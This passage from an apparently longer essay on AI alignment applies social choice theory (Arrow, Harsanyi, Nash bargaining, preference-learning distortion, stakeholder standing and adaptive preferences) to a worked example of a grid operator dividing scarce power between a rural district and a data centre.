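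*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest attack on preferences. It argues against the idea that a system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their preferences. The usual support for that idea is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the people and the system all satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and the system must prefer whatever everyone prefers, then the system's goal has to be a sum of the individuals' utilities with fixed weights.

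Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people or machines must satisfy those axioms. They also argue that the preferences developers collect may differ from what is good for people and from what those people would think right overall. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, without considering the authors. And if most labelers of harmful content do not notice a form of discrimination, a system that gives every labeler's answer equal weight will miss it too. Comparing one person's benefit with another's also requires a moral argument that utility theory cannot supply.

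Their remedies include a veto for copyright holders and, when disagreement is serious, putting all the weight on the person who objects most strongly. More generally, they want each AI system to follow standards suited to its social role, which all the relevant stakeholders would negotiate and agree on.

Such standards probably could not settle a shortage. Everyone can agree that a good grid operator avoids needless cuts, but the district and the data centre disagree about who should bear the necessary ones. Requiring everyone's agreement also gives each side a veto. If the company divides power proportionally until they agree, the data centre gets 75 of the 100 megawatts and the district gets 25. The data centre then has no reason to accept equal awards, which would reduce its share to 60, and the district has no reason to accept equal losses, which would reduce its share to 10. Whoever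 chooses the starting rule therefore largely determines the result. An agreement about many future shortages would leave more room for bargaining, since each side could give way where it cares less.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish the procedure a system uses from the standard people should use to judge the result. A vote could be the best practical way to reach a just allocation even if the vote is not what makes it just. Someone who holds the third view can therefore support a good deal of participation, as long as the result remains open to challenge.

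### When people disagree about the principles

People disagree about principles as well as about allocations. A utilitarian and a follower of Rawls would choose different values of α, so the question of who decides remains. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines three ways of giving AI values: crowdsourcing, human feedback, and written constitutions, which are lists of principles that developers train a model to follow. It argues that none of them provides enough justification or political legitimacy for morally controversial outputs when people reasonably disagree. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) similarly holds that the legitimacy of principles depends on first recognising people's right to speak about them.

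A defender can reply that being right is different from having the authority to decide. Disagreement does not show that every answer is equally good, and the 50 households could truthfully call the plan unjust even if the majority was entitled to vote on it. This is a good reason to keep principles as a standard for criticising decisions, but the grid company still needs a way to choose whose value of α to enter before the next hot afternoon.

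Rawls himself chose principles through a thought experiment, the veil of ignorance. People choose the rules for their society without knowing their own place in it or their own moral beliefs, so nobody can tailor the rules to suit themselves. Rawls expected them to protect the worst position, while Harsanyi, who used a similar device, expected them to maximise the average benefit. If the chooser is equally likely to be in either group, the three plans above have average benefits of 7, 6 and 5, so Harsanyi's chooser takes the first plan and Rawls's takes the third.

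The chances depend on who is behind the veil. If nine people in ten are residents, and the figures describe each person's benefit, the averages become 3, 4.4 and 5. Both choosers then pick the third plan.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) tested the veil of ignorance on 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant joined a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were actually bots. The players' four fields ranged from sparsely to densely wooded. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or maximize the total harvest, which meant helping players who already had good fields. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

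In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the disadvantaged. In the two largest, their odds of doing so were 2.6 and 2.2 times those of people who knew their field. The researchers then gave participants a new field at random and asked them to choose again. Some who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to lose from that choice. In the second study, 66% of those who had made it behind the veil kept to it, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Attitudes to risk explained little of the pattern. In the first study, they accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentioning fairness accounted for 51%. However, participants gave their reasons only after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds.

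The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", kept the charts of who would get what, and found no significant effect. Weidinger and colleagues take this as a sign that people need words to reason about morality. But the original wording mentioned the "most disadvantaged" players, which may have prompted some of the sympathy. The stakes were also small, with a top harvesting bonus of £1.50, and participants could choose between only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people supported maximising combined with a guaranteed floor, and suggest offering that choice in future. The results are decent evidence that the veil makes people less selfish in a game, but they do not show which α people would choose for a power grid, or that anyone who disagreed would have to accept that choice.

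Another reply is to look for principles that people already share. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. Some people support them because they hold human life sacred, others because they see them as part of a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. All of them could agree that a company must not cut the power to someone's ventilator to save money. According to Gabriel, however, rights against being harmed have wide support but rule out only some actions. Rights to goods and services give more guidance but have much less support.

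Thin agreement may be enough if rights only set limits. Gabriel describes two versions of this idea. Ronald Dworkin treats rights as trumps over the general good, and Robert Nozick treats them as side-constraints on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Suppose the district has a right to 15 megawatts, enough for medical equipment, water pumps and some cooling. The equal-losses rule would violate that right by giving the district only 10. The contested-garment rule, proportional division and equal awards would all respect it, and a regulator or a vote could choose between them. This answers much of the worry about imposing a doctrine, since people have to agree on the minimum but not on a complete theory of justice.

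Gabriel warns that it may be hard to make AI systems respect rights reliably if they learn by maximising a reward, because designers must specify the constraints fully in advance and the systems tend to satisfy them only approximately. A conventional grid optimiser can more easily enforce a right, since it can reject every plan that gives the district less than 15 megawatts. But it cannot resolve a conflict between rights. The data centre might host the region's emergency-call system and hospital records, and its owner might say they need at least 90 megawatts. The two minimums would then total 105 megawatts on a network that can deliver 100, and someone would have to check both figures and decide which essential use to cut first.

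## Whether group rankings can be combined without someone choosing the weights

Minimum rights can exclude some plans, but the grid company still has to choose among the rest. A neutral procedure that chose a plan from the groups' own rankings would be convenient, because nobody would have to decide how much each group counts.

Suppose three plans remain. Plan A is the cheapest, plan B serves the rural lines first, and plan C adds equipment that keeps the supply going when something fails. The customers are now the rural residents, the data centre and the other households on the network. Each group gives its favourite plan 10 points, its least favourite 0, and the remaining plan something in between.

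| Group | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural residents | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Data centre | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Other households | 10 | 6 | 0 |

With one vote per group, A beats B by two to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Whichever plan the company picks, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. The Borda rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking, produces a tie because every plan has one first place, one second and one third. Adding up the scores also produces a tie, with 16 for each plan.

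Every plan gives 10 points to one group, 6 to another and 0 to the third, so no rule that uses only these scores can break the tie without favouring a group or a plan in advance. The company has to either draw lots or count some groups more than others.

| Weights (rural, data centre, other households) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1, 1) | 16 | 16 | 16 | Tie |
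| People (20,000, 300, 200,000) | 2,001,800 | 1,400,000 | 123,000 | A |
| Rural doubled (2, 1, 1) | 16 | 26 | 22 | B |
| Megawatts (40, 120, 60) | 1,320 | 760 | 1,440 | C |

Someone could defend each of these weightings in good faith. Counting people treats everyone alike (the 300 are the data centre's staff). Doubling the rural weight makes up for years of worse service, and counting megawatts reflects how much each group depends on the network. The starting weights also matter. If the company began with headcounts and doubled the rural weight, A would still win. The rural weight would have to rise a little more than fourfold for B to overtake A.

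### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a rule for combining rankings might reasonably have to meet:

- **Any rankings.** The rule works whatever the groups happen to prefer.
- **A proper ranking.** The result runs from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never goes round in a circle.
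- **Unanimity.** If every group prefers one plan to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **No dictator.** No single group's preferences prevail every time.
- **Independence.** The collective order of two plans depends only on how the groups rank those two.

If there are at least three options and more than one voter, every rule for combining rankings fails at least one of the five conditions.

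| Method | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Majority votes between pairs of plans | A proper ranking |
| Borda rule | Independence |
| Most first places wins | Independence |
| One vote per person, with each group voting as a bloc | No dictator |
| Ranking one plan above another only if everyone agrees | A proper ranking, since most plans stay unranked |
| Majority votes, allowed only when opinions fit a certain pattern | Any rankings |
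| An official order fixed in advance | Unanimity |

The Borda rule's failure is easy to produce on the grid. Suppose the rural residents decide that they dislike C even more than A, and everything else stays the same. Plan A now gets 4 points and B still has 3, so A moves ahead of B although no group has changed its mind about A and B. Voting by headcount fails because it can make one group a dictator, though the word is harsh for such a large majority. The other households are 91% of the people, so if they vote together, their ranking always wins over that of the rural residents.

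Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along one line, such as how much to spend, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. With an odd number of voters, majority votes then produce a proper ranking, with the middle voter's favourite on top. The three groups don't fit this pattern, because every plan is somebody's last choice. But if the data centre's engineers learned in a meeting that B would also strengthen a line they use, and so ranked B above A, nobody would rank B last, and B would beat both other plans. Some theorists think discussion often brings preferences into this pattern, and results from deliberative opinion polls are consistent with that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. This is an advantage of deliberation over simply counting votes, though an operator cannot rely on it.

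Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and many actual sets can be combined without trouble. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he read the theorem as proof that government by the will of the people is incoherent. A more useful lesson is that rankings contain too little information.

### Comparing one group's loss with another's

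A ranking leaves out how much a group cares and how badly off it is. In the encyclopedia's example, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and the proposal is to take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. Their preferences would be the same if Paul were rich and Peter poor, so someone who saw only the rankings could not tell whether the transfer would help the poor person or hurt him.

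Utilitarian economists compared people's gains and losses until the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession that such comparisons had no scientific basis (Sen 1999, *The Possibility of Social Choice*). "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote. Without these comparisons, economists had only individual rankings, from which Arrow then derived his impossibility theorem.

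Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with scores is not enough to escape the impossibility. Scores can show that the gap between A and C is larger for the rural residents than the gap between C and B. But the impossibility remains if their points can't be compared with the data centre's. It helps to add an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgement that one party's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss, or that one party is worse off than another.

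Different principles of justice need different comparisons. To maximise the total, the company has to compare the sizes of gains and losses, but to help whoever is worst off, it only has to know who that is. It could also count the people below some shared line, such as a minimum supply, which requires only agreement on the line. The α scale from the theory of fair allocation, at values between 0 and 1, needs all three kinds of comparison. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even when gains and levels are both comparable, workable rules must ignore a range of questions about distribution.

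Scoring every group from 0 to 10, as in the example, already compares the groups, because it treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for each. Both groups' scores would drop from 10 to 0 even if B cost the data centre only a little profit while A left rural homes without heating. The usual objection to this method is that it treats someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets their favourite meal. Comparing hours without power is easier to defend than comparing feelings, but someone has to decide that hours are the right measure.

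Another option is to ask each group to grade the plans with words such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible", and rank each plan by its middle grade. This meets Arrow's conditions, adapted to grades, without adding or averaging how strongly groups feel. But it depends on the groups using the words in the same way. If one group's "terrible" is another's "acceptable", the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result closely similar to Arrow's applies.

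### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

John Harsanyi's theorem, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise as a basis for AI alignment, seems to derive weights from logic alone. The theorem combines rankings of lotteries, such as a 60% chance of plan B and a 40% chance of plan A, as Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Besides the axioms of rational choice, it assumes that one lottery is at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and better overall if it is also better for someone.

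If each group counts as one individual, the overall value of a plan must then be:

W = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃

Here each *w* is a positive weight and each *u* is a group's utility, a score with a precise meaning. If the rural residents' 6 for plan C is a utility, they find C exactly as good as a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A.

This result excludes any rule that depends only on the worst-off group, but it does not fix the weights. A utility scale has no natural unit, so multiplying a group's utilities by five and dividing its weight by five leaves the formula's value unchanged. Equal weights, headcounts, a doubled rural weight and megawatts all satisfy the theorem, and they led to a tie and three different winners.

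Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from choices between gambles may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was entitled to propose a definition. Even if that is right, it concerns the scale within one person's life, and Greaves treats comparisons between people as a separate matter.

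The unanimity condition is also less safe under risk than it looks. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, all three customer groups might accept a plan with no reserve supply because each expects the cuts to fall on another group.

### Rescaling and bargaining

Anyone who adds up scores has to control the scale each group uses, because multiplying all of a group's scores by a number above one has the same effect as raising its weight. Suppose the data centre's staff score the plans out of 100 and submit 60, 0 and 100. Their preferences are the same as before, but the totals become 70 for A, 16 for B and 106 for C. Even if they submit 6.6, 0 and 11, plan C wins with 17, against 16.6 for A and 16 for B.

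In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that doesn't require anyone to compare the groups' units. It ranks plans by multiplying together each party's gain over what it would get if the talks failed. If the data centre multiplies all its numbers by ten, including its result without a deal, every plan's product rises tenfold and the order stays the same.

But the result depends heavily on what happens without a deal. Suppose the company will make rolling cuts if the talks fail, and every group rates these cuts at −2, lower than the plan it likes least.

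| Value of no deal (rural, data centre, other households) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2 | 192 | 192 | 192 | Tie |
| −2, −1, −2 | 168 | 96 | 176 | C |
| −10, −2, −2 | 960 | 320 | 384 | A |

In the second row the data centre has bought generators, so it would suffer less without a deal, and its favourite plan wins. In the third row the rural residents would be in serious trouble without a deal, and the plan with the highest product is the one they like least. (Nash also let the parties draw lots between options, which the table leaves out.) This is a plausible prediction of how hard-headed negotiators would settle, but a much weaker standard of fairness, because it rewards whoever would suffer least without a deal. A regulator who decides what happens if the parties don't agree also strongly influences which plan wins.

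### False reports and redrawn groups

We have assumed so far that the groups report their rankings honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. This holds for every voting rule that accepts any rankings, always picks a single winner, lets at least three options win and doesn't let one voter decide every outcome.

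In the grid example, suppose the company uses the Borda rule and breaks ties in favour of the cheapest plan. If everyone ranks the plans honestly, A wins, which is the rural residents' last choice. If the rural residents pretend to prefer C to B, C wins with 4 points, while A gets 3 and B gets 2. No ranking the other households could submit would then make A win.

Some philosophers consider this kind of misreport harmless because the residents are backing a compromise they really prefer to the likely winner. Other defenders of voting point out that a manipulator needs to know how everyone else will vote, and that under some rules even a computer would struggle to find the best lie. These are good replies for a national election, but not for three customer groups whose interests everyone knows. The medieval writers on voting Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa recommended that voters first swear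 to tell the truth.

A group can also gain when someone changes how the groups are divided. If an official lists the data centre's owner and its customers as two groups with the same scores, equal weights give C 26 points, A 22 and B 16. The bargaining product has the same weakness, because each listed group contributes a factor. The official could also combine the rural residents and the other households into "residential customers" and average their two scores. Adding the data centre's scores then gives 11 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, so the data centre wins again, although its scores have not changed. If the official instead weights the average by headcount, A wins easily.

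Weighting by people or by megawatts removes the advantage of splitting a group, since splitting does not create more people or demand. But weighting by megawatts again rewards inflated claims. With the other two weights unchanged, C beats A only if the data centre asks for more than 90 megawatts, so a company that needed 80 would have a good reason to ask for 120.

### Training AI on pooled preferences

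The standard method of training language models on people's comparisons fits a single score to everyone's answers, so it behaves much like the Borda rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved this for cases where people differ in ways the developer has not recorded.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how much worse off this can leave people on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had. Each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. At β = 5, someone whose utilities for two answers differ by 0.1 chooses the preferred answer 62% of the time, and someone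 whose utilities differ by 1, the largest possible difference, does so 99% of the time.

If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only about 40% of the achievable average. Collecting more people's answers does not help, because single comparisons do not show how strongly people feel. Suppose one answer has a utility of 1 for 20% of people and 0 for the rest, while every other answer has a utility of 0 for that minority and 0.1 for the remaining 80%. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer and the majority leans slightly against it, so it wins about half its comparisons. The other answers also win about half of theirs against each other. Every comparison therefore comes out close to even, although the special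 answer's average utility is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08.

The standard method does worse than this minimum. When β is large, its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. The proven upper limit is the square of the minimum, or about 6.4 at β = 5. These bounds assume the developer can change the model's behaviour freely. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original, and the standard method's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The fitted score is most accurate for the answers people compared most often. If the model can hardly ever give those answers, it has to choose between others whose scores are unreliable.

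An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum in both settings. It uses Nash's idea of equilibrium, which is separate from his bargaining product. The developer trains the model to give a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. With the three grid plans, it would choose each plan a third of the time if each group had one vote, but would always choose A if each person had one vote. The method therefore handles the cycle, but someone still has to decide whose votes count.

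The standard method can rank two answers the wrong way round even when everyone agrees on their order. Halpern and colleagues explain that real scoring models cannot set each answer's score independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Adjusting those parameters to fit the comparisons that matter most to overall accuracy may therefore reverse a unanimous ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a rule based on head-to-head wins that respects both unanimity and majority preferences, provided that each person's ranking could have come from a scoring model of the same simple type.

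These worst-case proofs do not show how much benefit any existing model loses, and some of the loss looks avoidable. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals enough about the mix of opinions to optimise for the average or for a more equal result. But the developer still has to choose between those goals. Distortion itself is calculated from average utility on a shared scale, with everyone counted equally, so using it assumes an answer to the questions about comparison and weight that Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems leave open.

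### Public rules and hidden ones

If every rule has faults and somebody must choose the weights, the choice should arguably at least be public. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to apply a stated rule from the authority to choose the rule. When a language model recommends one option to two people with conflicting tastes, and nobody has told it how to combine those tastes, the model has chosen the rule. GPT-4o had to make this choice when the SEED-SET researchers told it to compromise fairly between four groups.

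*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that equal weights, population weights and protecting the worst-off express different moral priorities. It adds that in high-stakes settings the choice among them may need public participation or institutional backing, because predictive accuracy alone would not justify it.

Publishing the rule makes it easier to manipulate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand the rule can influence the result through the answers they give and the comparisons they supply. The data centre's operator cannot aim for 90 megawatts without knowing that the threshold exists. Secrecy is poor protection, though, because a large company with good analysts is more likely than a village to work out a hidden rule. Weights that outsiders can check, such as census figures or metered demand, would do more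 to prevent manipulation.

The best argument for a public rule is that each of the three plans wins under some reasonable weighting. A grid company with hidden weights could choose the plan it wanted and justify it afterwards. Publishing the weights before anyone draws up the plans makes this much harder, but it does not make the weights fair. If the company announced that it would count every person equally, the rural residents would still keep losing, though they would know why. The company could also publish the winner under several weightings. If the same plan won every time, nobody would need to argue about the weights, but here the winner changes with each weighting, so the residents and the data centre would know they had to argue about them.

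## Who counts as a stakeholder, and which of their preferences count

All of those weightings cover the same three customer groups. People elsewhere who use the data centre's services and the families who will live in the district in 30 years get no weight, because someone left them out before the weighing began.

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) separates three decisions behind any system that follows people's values: whose values to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The voting theorems concern aggregation.

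Baum argues that even designers who don't want to impose a view cannot leave all three to the system. They cannot "let the AI figure it out" by learning from society who ought to count, because the system has to learn from somebody, and whoever it learns from already has standing. Women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, if the grid company asked its current customers whether to count future ones, it would already have chosen the current ones to decide.

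Baum concludes that following society's values is less justified than its supporters think, since the designer makes ethical choices anyway. He is right that designers can't avoid such choices, but some choices decide more of the outcome than others. When a company gives every household a vote instead of picking the plan itself, it doesn't know which plan will win.

### Everyone affected, or everyone subject

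Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in the emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all".

The principle is hard to apply because the people a decision affects depend on what the decision is. Distant users may notice if the grid company cuts the data centre's supply, but not if it cuts the district's. The company therefore can't list the people affected and then let them decide. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) concludes that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect.

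The group of stakeholders grows as more options are considered. If the only question is how to split 100 megawatts, it might consist of the district, the data centre and the people who depend on them. If the company could also build a second power line, it includes every customer who would pay for the line. If the data centre might move, it includes residents of the places it might go. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin accepts the implication that everyone in the world would ideally vote on everything, though he grants that this may be politically impossible.

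He also argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with no interest in a question will vote at random and make no difference to the result. This is true only if there aren't too many of them. In a vote between the district's 20,000 residents and the data centre's 300 staff, the residents would lead by 19,700. If six billion other adults also voted by tossing coins, the number of their votes for each side would typically differ by tens of thousands, and the residents would win only about 60% of the time.

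The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote on a law to everyone who would be subject to it and nobody else. Its supporters start from the idea that free people make the laws they live under. They also think the principle fits existing electorates better. Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius dispute this in a paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022). They ask whether only polluters should vote on a pollution law, since the law binds them and not the people who drink the water.

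The Texas law on emergency cuts to large new data centres raises the same difficulty. On a narrow reading of the all-subjected principle, only the owners of large sites are subject to the law, so households that may depend on it for power would have no vote. On a wider reading, everyone in Texas is subject to it, because anyone who built a data centre there would have to comply. This gives households a vote, but for the wrong reason, because their stake is that they could lose power, and hardly any of them will ever build a data centre. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle.

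For a power shortage, the all-affected principle is the better guide to whose interests matter, but it doesn't imply that everyone should have an equal vote. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, propose that each person's vote count in proportion to how much the decision affects them. Suppose three villages vote on three repairs, and each repair matters greatly to a different village and slightly inconveniences the other two. With equal votes, every repair loses by two to one, but all three pass if each village has more than half the votes on its own repair.

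One objection is that rich people would get more votes because they have more at stake. Angell and Huseby answer that having a lot of money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a strong interest, and that a billionaire's loss on one investment may matter less than a poor community's loss of a place central to its way of life. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca prefer to give everyone the same total voting power and let them divide it among the decisions that affect them. An investor with equal stakes in ten power networks could then cast a tenth of a vote in each.

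People can also have influence without a vote. Fung and Gray point out that they can speak at a hearing, or the law can require the decision-maker to review how a plan affects them. Saunders argues in *Defining the demos* that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and some who have interests at stake are not agents. Rather than give them a vote, he would limit what a group may decide, just as individuals may not injure others. This suits people who cannot take part, but someone still has to set the limits.

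### Voting on who may vote

The company can't avoid choosing a principle by letting people vote on who should have a vote, because someone would first have to decide who takes part in that vote, and any earlier vote to settle that would raise the same question. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius gives the example of Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges. Only city residents could vote, although many people thought that regular commuters from the suburbs should have had a say. A second referendum on whether to include the commuters would have needed its own list of voters.

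The political theorists Frederick Whelan and Robert Dahl concluded that democratic theory cannot determine who the people are. Arrhenius disagrees, because democracy can be an ideal as well as a way of making decisions. The method needs a group to start with, but an ideal of fairly distributed power can help us judge whether it is the right group. The first list of voters can't come from a vote, since that vote would need its own list, but this doesn't mean that every list is equally good. A regulator who draws one up can still give reasons for it that others can challenge.

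### Whether a data centre has interests of its own

A data centre is a building, so any interests it had would be those of the company that runs it. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organisations can hold beliefs and goals that differ from those of their members. According to *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), they infer that such groups should have legal rights and responsibilities. But they think those rights should ultimately depend on what is good for individual people.

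*Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (Vaidya, 2025) argues that consciousness is not necessary for moral standing, and that corporations have standing because they are intelligent systems with preferences. If so, the grid company probably has standing too, and would be weighing its own interests against its customers'.

Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, take the middle position that organisations have no right to life or to vote, but that people can owe it to them to keep a promise. If the grid company signed a contract for 90 megawatts of firm supply, it has an obligation to the data centre's owner that it doesn't have to a company that merely wants 90. The owner's wish for more power than the contract promises creates no such obligation, and should count only as far as the extra power benefits people.

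There are several sets of people it might benefit, and the choice among them can reverse the result. Suppose a four-hour cut to the data centre would spare the district's 20,000 residents a four-hour blackout. With invented figures for the company's side, a simple headcount gives:

| Who has standing for the data centre | Number | Loss from the cut | Share of votes against the residents |
|---|---|---|---|
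| The company itself | 1 | $300,000 in profit | 0.005% |
| Its staff | 300 | A disrupted shift | 1.5% |
| Its shareholders | 3 million | 10 cents each | 99.3% |
| Its users | 5 million | An hour of slow service each | 99.6% |

The first and third rows describe the same $300,000, so including both would count it twice. Local taxpayers are missing from the table because they overlap with the other side. If the data centre's taxes pay for the district's school, the residents have an interest in keeping the centre in business, though one evening's cut would hardly threaten that.

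Weighting people by their stakes reduces the shareholders' influence to almost nothing, but the users are harder to dismiss. There are 250 users for every resident, and four hours without power divided by 250 is just under a minute. If a slow hour is worse for a user than a minute without power is for a resident, the users' total loss is greater. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon would probably refuse to add up the losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he describes a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and Scanlon thinks the station should do it however many people are watching. The residents' case is less extreme, but if someone's oxygen supply depends on the power, Scanlon's argument applies almost exactly.

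### Who speaks for people who are absent

Practical limits often determine who has standing. In the Pittsburgh food trial, for example, the people who ate the food had no vote. *WeBuildAI* gives the reasons in a footnote. The trial was about how the delivery service should operate, and earlier interviews suggested that food pantries don't tell their clients where the food comes from, so the researchers inferred that clients lacked the experience to judge how a policy would affect drivers and donors. The charity also had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organisations therefore spoke for their clients, and the researchers said they would look for ways to include clients later.

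The privacy reason is reasonable, though a pantry could have put up a notice asking for volunteers. The argument from experience is weaker, because clients know which days they have no food and whether they can cook what arrives. They may know nothing about delivery routes, but the researchers could have explained whatever they didn't know.

Using staff as representatives also gave clients unequal weight. Seven of the eight recipient organisations together served about 1,170 people a month, and the eighth was an animal shelter. One employee from a pantry with 500 clients, one from an after-school programme with 20 and one from the animal shelter each had three votes in 100. The clients had one of the strongest claims to a say under the all-affected principle, but the researchers recruited through the charity's contact list, which didn't include them.

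On the grid, the data centre's owner would be the natural representative of its distant users. Goodin suggests that a guardian should know what is good for the people it represents and be willing to act on it when their interests diverge from its own. The owner knows who the users are and what they use, but it gains from exaggerating how much they would suffer. It also has little reason to mention that it could move their work to another site without loss to them. A hospital that stores its records there would better represent its patients. The operator should also ask whether the users have an alternative, since the residents usually don't.

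Future residents can't appoint anybody. Goodin thinks parents protect the near future tolerably well, because they know and care about their children. A power line lasts for decades, so many of its future users are already children in the district, but people who will move there later have no parents among today's customers. Goodin doesn't expect family feeling to protect the distant future. He assumes two children per person and a new generation every 30 years, which would give someone alive today 1,024 descendants in the generation born 300 years from now (he gives the figure as 256), and he thinks nobody can take a particular interest in so many people. He suggests public duties towards future generations instead, perhaps with a commissioner who can object when the state breaches them.

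A representative for future people also needs a discount rate to compare their losses with present ones. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people discounted the future at annual rates ranging from −6% to infinity. At 5%, an outage 30 years from now counts about a quarter as much as one today. At −6% it counts more than six times as much, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. If the commissioner took the rate from a survey, the choice of survey could matter more than the decision to appoint a commissioner.

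### Residents who say they don't mind

Even people who are present and able to answer may have preferences that seem a poor basis for a decision. Suppose rural residents lose power for 40 hours a year and suburban residents for two. When the power company asks how bad an hour's outage is on a scale from 0 to 10, the rural residents, who are used to outages, say 2 and the suburban residents say 6. Software that minimises the total badness would then move outages from the suburbs to the rural area wherever it could, because each household-hour moved would lower the total by 4 points. If the rural residents got used to the extra outages too, they might answer 1 the next time.

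Some residents may lack information. They might think trees make outages unavoidable, or not know that the suburbs lose only two hours. John Harsanyi held that a person's "true" preferences are what count, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. The company can get closer to these preferences by publishing the outage figures and asking residents again, but to identify them fully it would have to guess what residents would conclude under conditions nobody has ever met. Baum doubts that such idealised preferences are always better, since careful reasoning has led some philosophers to extreme conclusions, such as that it is wrong to have children. Someone would also have to decide whether the imagined residents reflect alone or together.

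Information won't help if the residents know the figures and have stopped caring. The political theorist Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The process is unconscious, unlike a deliberate decision to live with less. Elster asked why satisfying wants should be the test of justice if a lack of options has shaped those wants. Amartya Sen made a similar point about severe deprivation. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect little, not that they were healthier.

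This seems the best description of many residents who accept 40 hours, but not all. A household with a wood stove and a hand pump loses less in an outage. But it may have bought the stove because the supply was so bad, in which case the company would be using the household's own spending as a reason to keep neglecting it. Elster's work suggests a test. Someone who has tried both options and still prefers the old one has probably learned something about them, whereas a preference that reverses whenever the options change was probably an adaptation. The company could give the district a year of reliable power and then ask again. It could also follow Sen and measure the effects of outages on residents, such as spoiled food and missed medical treatment, instead of how residents feel about them.

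Other residents might accept long outages if the data centre suffers longer ones. Harsanyi would exclude preferences that come from malice, envy or resentment, because he thought people count each other's preferences out of general goodwill, which gives nobody a reason to help one person hurt another. Excluding the spite would help these residents, since they presumably want power like everyone else. But some of what looks like resentment may be a complaint about fairness. If the data centre got a new line within a year while the district waited ten years, a rule that discards angry answers could discard evidence of unfair treatment.

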